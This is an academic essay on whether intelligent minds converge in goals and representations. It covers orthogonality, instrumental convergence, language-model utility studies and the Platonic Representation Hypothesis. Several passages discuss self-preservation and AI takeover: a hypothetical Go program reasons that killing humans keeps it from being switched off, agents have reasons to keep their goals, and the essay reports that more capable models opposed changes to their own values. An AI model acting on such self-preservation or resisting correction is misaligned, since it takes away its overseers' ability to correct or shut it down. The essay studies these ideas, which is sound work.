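In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) question whether a single notion of intelligence can fill every role that Bostrom and others give it. They examine a standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, which allows such an AI to have goals disastrous for us.

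Müller and Cannon think the argument's premises are both true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Orthogonality holds for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. But an AI would need *general* intelligence to escape human control, and they think this includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved version of a program that plays the board game Go. In the standard story, the program can realise that it won't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and forbid the third.

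Haggstrom (2021) maintains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the argument for existential risk holds up against this criticism. One possible reply is to let the program consider whether anything is more important than Go. The program needs some way to judge importance, and if it judges everything by how much that thing helps it win at Go, it will conclude that nothing is more important than Go.

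Müller and Cannon argue that because humans reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, a mind that far exceeds us should be able to do so too. In one of their examples, an adult playing chess with a child decides to lose so that both enjoy the game. But the adult gives up her aim of winning because she already cares about the child's enjoyment, and a mind with only one final goal has no other goal that could give it a reason to revise that one.

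A defender of orthogonality could also say that nobody can improve their final goals, because every goal is as good as any other. Müller and Cannon reply that defenders haven't made this assumption explicit or argued for it. The assumption would also be awkward for people who warn about human extinction, since it would make extinction bad only relative to certain goals.

Even if general intelligence brings the ability to revise one's goals, different minds might revise them in different directions rather than converge. Suppose two friends value both loyalty and honesty and have never had to choose between them. After much thought, one puts loyalty first and the other honesty. Each now has a clearer set of values, but their values are less alike than before.

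### When knowledge changes a goal

The *obliqueness thesis* falls between orthogonality and convergence. It holds that a mind's values tend to change as it becomes more intelligent, but that minds don't all end up with the same values.

One argument for the thesis is that an agent's goals depend on its picture of the world. Suppose an agent's final goal is to keep ships as far as possible from the edge of the world, and it then learns that the Earth is round. It might decide to keep ships away from the poles, to keep them away from danger of any kind, or that there is nothing left to do. The agent has to reinterpret its goal, but its new knowledge doesn't determine which interpretation it should choose.

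Another argument is that intelligent agents have reasons to make their preferences consistent. Imagine someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. If she has cocoa, she will pay a penny to exchange it for coffee, another penny to exchange the coffee for tea, and a third to exchange the tea for cocoa. She is back where she started and three pennies poorer. She can escape by reversing any one of her three preferences, which gives her three possible rankings:

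- tea, coffee, cocoa
- coffee, cocoa, tea
- cocoa, tea, coffee

Two people who started with the same inconsistent preferences could therefore correct them in different ways and end up with different favourite drinks. Greater consistency rules out some sets of preferences, as the exclusion premise requires, but it may leave many others possible.

The obliqueness thesis is compatible with Bostrom's claim about what is possible. He allows that an agent may have to translate its goal when its picture of the world changes. An agent that already understands physics could start with a goal that it doesn't need to translate. The thesis is a more serious challenge to the assumption that designers can choose an agent's goals first and increase its intelligence later without affecting those goals.

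### Different goals, similar means

Agents with unrelated final goals may still want many of the same things as means to those goals. Stephen Omohundro described this pattern in AI systems in 2008, and Bostrom calls it *instrumental convergence*. He argues that certain instrumental goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

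An agent that wants anything to happen in the future usually has a reason to survive, so that it can help make that happen. It also has a reason to keep its present final goals, because a future self with different goals might not pursue them. Most agents would also benefit from greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

Even a modest goal can lead an agent to seek resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent might continue as long as it had nothing better to do.

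Agents don't always have reason to keep or increase their intelligence. A young sea squirt swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs as much. Similarly, an agent with reliable advisers may not want to spend resources on becoming more intelligent itself.

Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise these instrumental reasons, so minds could become more alike in this respect as they become more intelligent. But two agents that both want to preserve themselves don't want the same thing. Kant tells a story in which King Francis I of France says that he wants just what his brother Charles wants, when each wanted Milan for himself.

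The table compares what two agents, A and B, would want if they shared each goal.

| Shared goal | What A wants | What B wants |
|---|---|---|
| "Preserve myself" | A survives | B survives |
| "Acquire resources" | A has the energy and materials | B has the energy and materials |
| "Keep my final goals" | A's goals stay as they are | B's goals stay as they are |
| "Let there be more trees" | More trees | More trees |

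Only the last goal gives A and B the same preferences about the world. The first three contain a hidden "I" or "my", like the self-locating beliefs of Lewis's two gods. If there are 100 units of energy and each agent wants as much as possible for itself, their shared goal makes them rivals, because the other can't have any unit that one of them gains.

A mind's desire to keep its final goals works against convergence. If one mind wants sand and another wants paperclips, then the more strongly both protect their goals, the longer they will stay different. Armstrong makes a similar point against the idea that all superintelligent AIs would converge on a few goals. Designers who expected this would try to prevent it, because they would want their AIs to keep the goals the designers had chosen.

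Rival agents don't have to fight, since they may have enough resources to survive side by side, and each may gain more from trade than from conflict. Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent has a reason to change its final goals. For example, if others can inspect its mind, it may benefit from adopting the final goal of keeping its promises, because they will then trust it.

Armstrong suggests that agents with different goals could go further by negotiating a combined goal and merging into a single system. The agent that wants sand and the one that wants paperclips could both come to want a certain mixture of the two. This would be real convergence in final goals, but the result would depend on where the agents started, so a different pair might agree to pursue music and concrete.

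### What language models say they prefer

Language models provide some evidence about whether more capable systems have more similar preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models repeatedly choose between two outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders to account for any tendency to choose the first option.

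Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers concentrated on the most informative ones. They then looked for utilities that would explain each model's choices. Their method gives every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. To predict how often a model will choose x over y, the method first divides the difference between the two averages by their combined spread:

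$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The cumulative normal distribution then turns d into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, it is about 84%.

More capable models had more consistent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle like the one with tea, coffee and cocoa. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in 25% of sets.

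Mazeika and colleagues compared pairs of models by calculating the cosine similarity of their utilities for the same outcomes. This is 1 if one model's list of utilities is a scaled-up copy of the other's, near 0 if the lists are unrelated, and −1 if they are exact opposites. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, had substantially more similar utilities. The researchers also compared each model with the four closest to it in MMLU score and found that utilities varied much less among more capable models.

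Part of the increase could come from stronger models giving more consistent answers. If two models have identical preferences but chance accounts for half the variation in each one's measured utilities, the correlation between the two sets of measurements will be only about 0.5. If chance accounts for a tenth, the correlation will be about 0.9. Weak models could therefore look less alike than strong ones even if their preferences were just as similar. But consistency alone doesn't make models agree, because two perfectly consistent models could have opposite preferences.

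The forced choices are another limitation, because a model that only slightly preferred parrots to goldfish, but always chose parrots, would look the same as one with a strong preference. What a model says it prefers may also not match how it behaves. Mazeika and colleagues tested this with open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest measured utility a little over 60% of the time.

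Mazeika and colleagues suggest that the models converge because they learned from overlapping data. This is plausible, and it would also explain why more capable models converge more. The best students in a class may give very similar answers because they have all mastered the same textbook, while the weaker students each make different mistakes. A class with another textbook might converge on other answers.

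The models' political preferences fit this explanation. The researchers measured preferences about 150 US policies and compared the models with simulations of more than 30 politicians and other political figures. The models formed a tight cluster, in line with earlier reports that they lean left. Highly intelligent people, such as Oppenheimer and von Neumann, don't cluster like this, so intelligence alone is unlikely to be the cause.

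Some of the preferences also look more like accidents of training than moral discoveries. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a ratio that no major moral theory supports.

The results on instrumental goals are mixed. More capable models were more opposed to future changes in their own values, as Bostrom's account predicts. But they did not favour outcomes that gave an AI power without coercion any more than weaker models did, and they were less favourable to coercive power. Developers train models to avoid endorsing violence, which may explain the last result.

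To separate the effect of intelligence from that of shared data, researchers could train equally capable models on very different texts and see whether their preferences became more alike as the models improved. They could also give similar models different kinds of further training. Mazeika and colleagues took a step in this direction by retraining a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, with members based on US census data. The model's political bias fell, even in situations that were not part of the training. Its new preferences came from the assembly the researchers chose, and they could have chosen a different one.

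## Do neural networks become more alike as they improve?

Artificial neural networks are a good test case for the population reading because researchers can train many of them separately, show them all the same thousand photographs, and record exactly how each one responds internally. Nobody can do this with people. The question here is whether systems that learn better also become more alike inside, and it doesn't depend on whether the networks have minds.

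Researchers usually compare two neural networks by checking which inputs each one encodes similarly. A layer of a network encodes each input as a vector, a list with one number for each unit in the layer. Comparing these lists number by number wouldn't work, because the 17th number in one network has no particular connection with the 17th in another, and the lists may have different lengths. But if each network gives a husky and a wolf nearly the same vector, and a teapot a very different one, their representations are alike in that respect even if none of the numbers match.

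Another method, model stitching, tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple connecting layer, train that layer, and measure how well the hybrid performs. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi connected a network trained to recognise objects with one trained to recognise places, and the hybrid still performed well. They also found that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones.

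### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The current debate began with *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that the representations of neural networks with different data and training goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. Photographs and sentences are like shadows of the same objects, and a good enough learner might work out the objects from either.

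Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. One is that the more tasks a network must do, the fewer representations work for all of them. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins call this the *contravariance principle*, meaning that harder goals have fewer solutions. A network that only sorts photographs into day and night could use just the brightness of each one. If it must also name the animals in them and judge how far away they are, it needs more than brightness. But a small share of the representations could still be a large number, as with possible minds.

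Greater size may also make networks more alike. Suppose one representation is best for a certain kind of training. Small networks may be unable to form it, so two with different designs will end up with different substitutes. Larger networks can form more representations, so they are more likely to find the best one. But if several representations are equally good, larger networks might just get better at finding different ones.

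The remaining cause is that training favours simple solutions. A very large network could fit its data in countless complicated ways, but networks tend to find simple ones, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows stronger with size. Networks that all arrive at the simplest solution will arrive at the same one if they share a standard of simplicity. AIXI agents with different reference machines don't share one, and networks with different designs may not either, because a solution that is simple for one design can be complicated for another.

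### When two learners must agree

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which certain learners would have to converge. These learners are *contrastive*, which means they learn to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. With enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, such a learner gives any two observations a and b a similarity of

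$$K(a,b) = \ln\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

plus a constant. P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of the two observations, and P(a,b) is the probability that a pair from close together in time consists of a and then b. For example, suppose each observation has a 10% chance of being a gull and a 10% chance of being a beach. If gulls and beaches had nothing to do with each other, 1% of the pairs would be a gull and then a beach. If the real figure is 5%, the ratio is 5 and the similarity is about 1.6.

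Now suppose one learner sees only pictures and another reads only sentences. Every event in their world has exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events share either. The picture of the gull therefore appears near the picture of the beach exactly as often as the sentence about the gull appears near the sentence about the beach. Both learners face the same probabilities, so they learn the same similarities.

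Real pictures and sentences don't match up like this. Thousands of different photographs fit the caption "a dog on a beach", and Huh and colleagues admit that it's hard to see how any picture could convey a belief in freedom of speech. Colours match up better. They measured how often colours occur near each other in small photographs, and separately how language models encode 20 colour words. Both methods gave roughly the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

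### How similar the networks were

To measure similarity in real networks, Huh and colleagues mainly used the *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. They take an item, such as a photograph, and find the k other items whose vectors are closest to it in each network, usually with k set to 10. If 3 of the 10 neighbours are the same in both networks, that item scores 0.3. The score for the two networks is the average over all n items:

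$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of item i's neighbours in networks A and B. The score is 1 if all the neighbours match. If the networks are unrelated, it averages k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours among n = 1,024 items. The score does not reflect how far away the neighbours are.

Huh and colleagues compared how 78 vision networks represented 1,000 photographs of places. They also tested each network on 19 image-recognition tasks, counting a task as solved if the network did at least 80% as well as the best one. Networks that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another's than weak networks did.

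The choice of networks may explain part of this. Forty-nine of the 78 had the same small design, and each was trained on a different set of images, some of them synthetic. A network trained only on artificial patterns will probably be poor at recognising real objects and will also encode them in an unusual way. The weak networks may therefore have differed from each other mainly because they were trained on different images.

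The comparison between vision and language is more striking because the networks learned from different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely, and better vision models were also closer matches for the language models.

However, even the most similar pairs scored only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, meaning that fewer than two in ten neighbours matched. This is about sixteen times the level expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. Longer captions raised the scores, which suggests that some of the gap comes from details that short captions leave out.

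They also concede several limits to the hypothesis. They had not seen the same convergence in some fields, such as robotics. A system with one narrow purpose might do better with a shortcut than with a general model of reality. AI researchers also often try to imitate human abilities, and they favour designs that suit the available computer chips. These preferences could make networks more alike even if very different kinds of intelligence were possible.

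### Why size inflates the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that some measures give large networks high scores even when the networks have nothing in common. One of these is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). To calculate linear CKA, researchers make a table for each network that lists how similar its vectors are for every pair of items. They adjust the tables for their averages and take the cosine similarity of the two tables. CKA is a global measure because it uses all the pairs. Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA in their early attempts. They preferred the neighbour score partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

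CKA tends to rise with a network's width, the number of units in a layer. Random vectors with many numbers are nearly always almost perpendicular to each other. The table for a wide network of random vectors therefore shows each item as similar to itself and unrelated to everything else. Two tables with this pattern match well, even though the vectors behind them are random. For n items and two networks of width d, the CKA of purely random vectors is roughly

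$$\frac{d}{d+n}$$

With 1,024 items, this is about 0.5 for networks with 1,024 units in a layer and about 0.89 for networks with 8,192. The chance level of the neighbour score doesn't depend on layer width.

Deeper networks can also seem more alike by chance. Researchers don't know in advance which layers of two networks will match best, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each give 144 scores to choose from, and two with 40 layers each give 1,600. The highest score tends to rise with the number of scores, even by chance, just as one roll of a die averages 3.5 but the highest of ten rolls averages about 5.8.

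Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each image with the caption of some other image, chosen at random, and recalculate the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. After doing this many times, they find a threshold c that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then convert the real score s to

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right)$$

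For example, if the real score is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.20, the calibrated score is 0.375. A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

They applied this method to the same kind of data as before, 1,024 image and caption pairs from Wikipedia, and compared 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. After calibration, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

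A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, but Gröger and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent global convergence came from width and depth. They propose an *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, which predicts that as networks become more capable, their representations become more alike in which items are close to each other, but not in how far apart the items are. This is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because if the distances between items are the same in two networks, each item must also have the same neighbours in both.

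### Neighbours, links and distances

The neighbour score is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances and a local one that uses them.

The global measure used by You and colleagues is based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through other items. For example, the tree connecting 1,024 towns with as little road as possible would have 1,023 roads. The measure counts the links that two networks' trees have in common, ignoring their lengths. After calibration, this overlap generally increased with model size, much as the neighbour score did.

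They then gave less weight to neighbours or links whose distances differed between the two networks. A parameter τ sets how strict the comparison is. The weight of a shared link is

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\ln(d_A/d_B)|}{\tau}\right)$$

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks, after adjustment for the overall scale of each. The last two columns of the table show how much of the average score survived across the 204 pairs of models.

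| τ | Weight of a link 10% longer in one network | Local score kept | Global score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores were bound to fall, since a stricter comparison can only reduce the weights. The increase with model size also weakened, both locally and globally, which is more informative. You and colleagues therefore think that networks converge on which items are related, at both scales, and much less on the distances between them.

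It's less clear that their tree is a global measure, because a minimum spanning tree links every item to its nearest neighbour. If a town had no road to the nearest other town, the engineer could build one and close a longer road, and all the towns would still be connected. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that vision and language models shared. The models shared more of the other links than chance would predict, but larger models have not been shown to share more of them.

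Shi and colleagues also question the evidence against global convergence. The threshold for the highest score depends on the layers that score highest by chance, which may not be the layers where the networks really agree. Suppose one layer has a real score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and another has a real score of 0.48 and a threshold of 0.45. On its own, the first layer would get a calibrated score of 0.375. With both layers included, the highest real score is still 0.50, but the threshold for the highest shuffled score is at least 0.45, so the calibrated score is at most 0.09.

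In one family of language models, the highest similarity score rose with model size before calibration but fell with size after it. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers at a fixed depth, calibration didn't reverse the trend. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question.

### How fine the agreement is

The neighbour score has its own weakness, because it depends on how many items there are to choose from. In a collection of 1,000 photographs there may be only two cars, so any sensible network will make them neighbours. In a collection of millions, a vision model may match a car with one at the same angle, while a language model that reads the captions matches it with one of the same make. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't match. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example.

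When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the score for a typical vision model and language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, stayed stable. The score between vision and language models also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was always 1% of the collection. They conclude that the two kinds of model group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within those categories differently.

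Shi and colleagues point out that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a set of 15 million than in a set of 1,024. This explains the low score, but the models still agree poorly at close range. Networks approaching the same representation would have to agree at every range, so the result still counts against the claim that they are doing so.

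Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original comparison with newer language models and found that similarity levels off as models become more capable. The earlier comparisons mostly used language models from families released in 2022 and 2023, which are far weaker than the best models now, so the original trend covered only a limited range of ability.

The way networks encode objects may explain why neighbours match better than distances. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that a network's vector for an object is roughly a sum of vectors for its attributes, such as "animal", "furry" and "grey". A husky shares many attributes with a wolf and few with a teapot, so every good network will put the husky nearer the wolf. But one network may give more weight to fur and another to colour, which will make the distances differ.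 To support this explanation, the researchers extracted attribute-like features from different networks and found that these usually matched better than the original vectors.

### More tasks, more ability or the same design

Comparisons between existing models can't easily show what causes their similarity, because better models also tend to be larger and to have more data. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence* describes a more controlled experiment, which trained small networks on geometric tasks about the positions of real cities. Networks trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways, such as threads, surfaces or scattered clusters. Networks trained on several tasks were more alike, even when their combinations of tasks differed, and a network trained on seven tasks developed something that looked like a map of the world.

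This is good evidence for the contravariance principle, since the researchers set how many tasks each network had. But every task depended on the same city coordinates, so one map could help with all of them. Tasks with less in common, such as recognising birdsong and playing chess, might not lead to a shared arrangement.

*The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) examines ability and size separately. It compares 14 networks that process electrical recordings of the brain, using recordings from six people who watched three hours of a television comedy. The researchers measured a network's ability by how accurately they could recover standard features of the recordings, such as the strength of different brain rhythms, from its representations. More able networks were more similar to networks from other families, as measured by both shared neighbours and CKA, but larger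 networks weren't consistently more similar.

The CKA result is evidence for global convergence because the researchers corrected for chance. They did this by shifting one recording in time relative to the other, which preserves the smoothness of each but breaks the connection between them. However, the measure of ability is close to a measure of similarity, because two networks that accurately encode the strength of the same brain rhythms already have that information in common.

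A network's design can also matter as much as its ability. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen next in five simulated environments, including a maze and a task with a rope. Each system had a fixed vision network, which supplied information about the scene, and a predictor that learned. All the predictors had the same design. Most of the vision networks were transformers, the design behind current language models, and one was a ResNet, an older type that scans an image with small filters.

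The researchers compared each system's predictor with the predictor from one of the best systems, which used a transformer. Other transformer predictors generally became more like it during training, but the ResNet predictor didn't. The ResNet system was also the worst in several environments, but lower ability doesn't fully explain the difference. In the maze, it reached the goal in 76% of trials, slightly more often than three of the transformer systems, and its representations were still the least similar to the top system's.

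### Common data or common intelligence

Shared errors and arbitrary choices are useful in comparisons of language models because the truth can't explain why the models agree on them. Two students who both give the right answer to a sum needn't have copied from each other, but if both say that 17 + 26 is 52, we may start to wonder whether they did.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

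The models seem to become more alike as they become more able, but we would not expect them to converge on mistakes if they were approaching the truth. Overlapping training data is a likely cause, since a widespread misconception will be in every model's data. The overlap may also explain the models' similar preferences. Another possibility is that able models rule out the silly wrong answers and are left with the same plausible one. Question sets also contain mistakes, and if the official answer is wrong, the best models may all give the right answer and be marked wrong.

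Open-ended requests avoid this last problem because they have no official answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 such requests from real users and studied the responses of many language models. In response to one request, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, with settings that allowed random variation. Nearly all the metaphors compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver.

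There is no reason to think a more intelligent mind would have to compare time to a river, since poets have also compared it to a thief, a healer and a winged chariot. The models probably used the river metaphor because it is common in their training texts, and because developers train them further to give answers that people tend to like.

Several results about representations also suggest that data makes models more alike. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree more closely about common words than about rare ones. They think each model's vector for a word contains an error that is inversely proportional to the square root of how often the model sees the word, so a word four times as common would have half the error. On this account, more data would bring models closer together even if they became no better at learning from it.

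*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more similar than trained ones, with a score of 0.864 on the similarity measure CKA, compared with 0.612 after training. The paper attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared designs and shared statistics in the data. The untrained score shows how much similarity can come from design alone. But the comparison doesn't rule out that training brings models closer in useful ways, because two networks can be alike in a trivial way before training and in a more interesting way afterwards.

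Vision and language models may agree partly because both learned from records of what humans notice. Their agreement is harder to explain by shared data, since one kind of model is trained only on images and the other only on text, but people took the photographs and wrote the captions. They photograph dogs, weddings and mountains much more often than the undersides of tables, and they describe what they find interesting. Koepke and colleagues recall the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each animal lives in its own perceptual world, so that a tick responds to warmth and a bat to echoes. Networks that learned from a tick's or a bat's experience would be a more demanding test of convergence.

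*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and found that larger language models tend to match human brain activity better, although one study found that size made no difference after correcting for the width of the models.

Intelligence may still have a real effect on similarity. Good learners that study the same world should find some of the same regularities in it. In the experiment with cities, for example, the more able networks all discovered something about where the cities are. But this similarity depends on the world as well as on the learners, so two excellent learners in worlds with different geography should form different maps.

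### From shared representations to shared states

Even a perfect match between two networks' similarities might not show that they represent the same things. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever an animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. We want to say that the state represents a dog and that the animal sometimes mistakes a horse for one. But the state correlates more reliably with "dog or badly lit horse" than with "dog", so we can't determine what it represents from correlation alone.

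On one influential view, what a state represents depends on how the rest of the system uses it. Landau and Keren argue that similarity scores don't measure this use. Two people might sort a box of coins into the same piles, one by country and the other by metal, if each country's coins were made of a different metal. Likewise, the scores could show that networks organise information in similar ways without showing that they have the same beliefs about the world.

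Matching similarities also don't show what it is like to have the representations, if it is like anything. Philosophers have long imagined two people whose experiences of colour are systematically swapped, so that one sees red where the other sees green. If the swap preserved all the similarities between colours, both people would agree that orange is closer to red than to blue, and comparing their judgements would never reveal the difference.

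In any case, the limit premise requires much more than a shared representation, because a mind's state at a given moment depends on what it is encoding as well as how it encodes it. Two networks that encoded every possible picture in exactly the same way would still be in different states if one were processing a picture of a storm and the other a picture of a cake. Their states would match only if they were processing the same picture and nothing in their memories made a difference.

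## Would competition leave one kind of mind or many?

The networks in these comparisons didn't have to compete with each other. Minds that share a world may compete for energy, land or computing power. If they do, some kinds will spread while others die out. So a kind of mind can be possible, and even highly intelligent, without lasting long. If competition left only one kind, the population reading could be true even though many other minds are possible.

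### Hutter's two predictions

In his paper on whether intelligence can explode, Hutter makes two predictions that seem to conflict. He imagines a society of software minds with rapidly growing computing power. The minds that want to acquire as much of that power as they can will tend to get more of it than the rest. They will spread until nearly every mind wants resources, whatever goals the original designers chose. This goes further than instrumental convergence, because the remaining minds want resources as a goal and not just as a means. Greater intelligence also helps a mind compete, so Hutter expects the society to approach one made up of AIXIs.

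Hutter's other prediction is an explosion of diversity. Software is easy to copy and change, so people could experiment with new kinds of software mind. Some would run much faster than others, and designers would build minds for particular economic niches, like those human specialists fill now. Hutter quotes the philosopher Andy Clark, who expects a "new Cambrian explosion of body and mind". The original, about 540 million years ago, produced most of the major groups of animals.

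Both predictions could come true at different times. Hutter expects diversity long before computing power reaches its limits, and presents the society of AIXIs as a possible end point. Specialists could persist even within that society, because agents close to AIXI can still differ in experience.

Whether the society gets that far depends on how it uses its extra computing power. Hutter points out that if the society only creates more minds, each mind's share of that power stays limited, and so does its intelligence. He also notes that bacteria survive and multiply well without being intelligent. A mind that uses its resources to make a thousand simple copies might outcompete one that uses them to think.

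Another difficulty is that AIXI's optimality holds only in environments that a computer could simulate. In a society of AIXIs, each agent's environment includes the others, which no computer can simulate. The best policy for each agent may also depend on the others' policies.

### When success depends on others

The selection model described earlier gave each policy a fixed score, so strong selection eliminated all but the best. Biologists call selection *frequency-dependent* when a type's success depends on how common it is. The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) uses to study how animals fight.

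Two animals want the same prize, such as a territory. A hawk fights until it wins or gets injured. A dove only makes threatening displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. Suppose the prize adds 2 to an animal's expected number of offspring and an injury subtracts 4. When two hawks meet, each has an equal chance of gaining 2 or losing 4, so they average −1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets the whole prize and the dove gets nothing. When two doves meet, each has an equal chance of getting the prize, so they average 1 each.

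| Share of hawks | Average result for a hawk | Average result for a dove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | −0.7 | 0.1 |

Hawks do better than doves when hawks are rare and worse when they are common, so the population settles at a mix of the two. The stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury, so it is half when the loss is twice the prize. If the prize is worth more than the loss, everyone becomes a hawk.

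The animals would do better if they were all doves, averaging 1 each instead of the 0.5 they get in the mix. But a single hawk among them would get 2 from every contest, and its offspring would spread.

Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, show what happens to such a mix as selection gets stronger. In their model, two individuals meet at random and one replaces the other. If selection is weak, the winner is almost a matter of chance, and if it is very strong, the more successful individual nearly always wins. In a very large population, the share of hawks x changes at the rate

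$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\tanh\left[\frac{\beta}{2}\,(\pi_H-\pi_D)\right]$$

Here β is again the strength of selection, and π_H and π_D are the average results for hawks and doves. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Suppose an accident leaves the population with 60% hawks, so that hawks average 0.2 less than doves. The share of hawks initially falls by about 2.4 percentage points per unit of time if β is 1, and by about 18 points if β is 10. Stronger selection restores the mix faster, so selection pressure alone doesn't necessarily make a population uniform.

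Chance can still eliminate a type. Traulsen and colleagues' model has no mutations, so a type that dies out never returns, and any finite population eventually becomes uniform. But *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) reports that the time this takes grows exponentially with population size in games like this one. At the extreme of strong selection, however, the population stays trapped around the mix and never becomes uniform, according to *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009).

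Frequency dependence doesn't always preserve variety. *Emerging Diversity in a Population of Evolving Intransitive Dice* (2022) studies a population of dice that compete by rolling the higher number. Some sets of dice beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. For example, a die with the numbers 2, 4 and 9 beats one with 1, 6 and 8 in five out of nine rolls. The second die beats one with 3, 5 and 7 equally often, and the third beats the first. According to the paper, a population should end up either with one dominant die or with several that form such a circle. If we pick three dice at random, each with fewer than 15 sides, the chance that they form a circle is below about 20%.

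Plankton suggest that variety can last in nature even when competition is intense. A great many species coexist, even though the ocean looks much the same over huge distances and we might expect one superior species to replace all the others. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave several reasons for this. Putting more energy into any one ability brings smaller and smaller gains, and leaves less energy for other abilities. Each successful species also creates opportunities for others, such as those that eat it.

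Light and nutrients in the ocean vary with depth and season, which could explain part of the variety among plankton. Unlike plankton, an intelligent agent might redesign itself and imitate its rivals.

### One mind in different roles

Even a stable mix of hawks and doves can come from one kind of mind. Maynard Smith and Parker point out that the mix can take two forms. Half the animals might always fight while the other half never do, or the animals might be genetically identical and each fight half the time. An observer who only counted fights couldn't tell the two populations apart.

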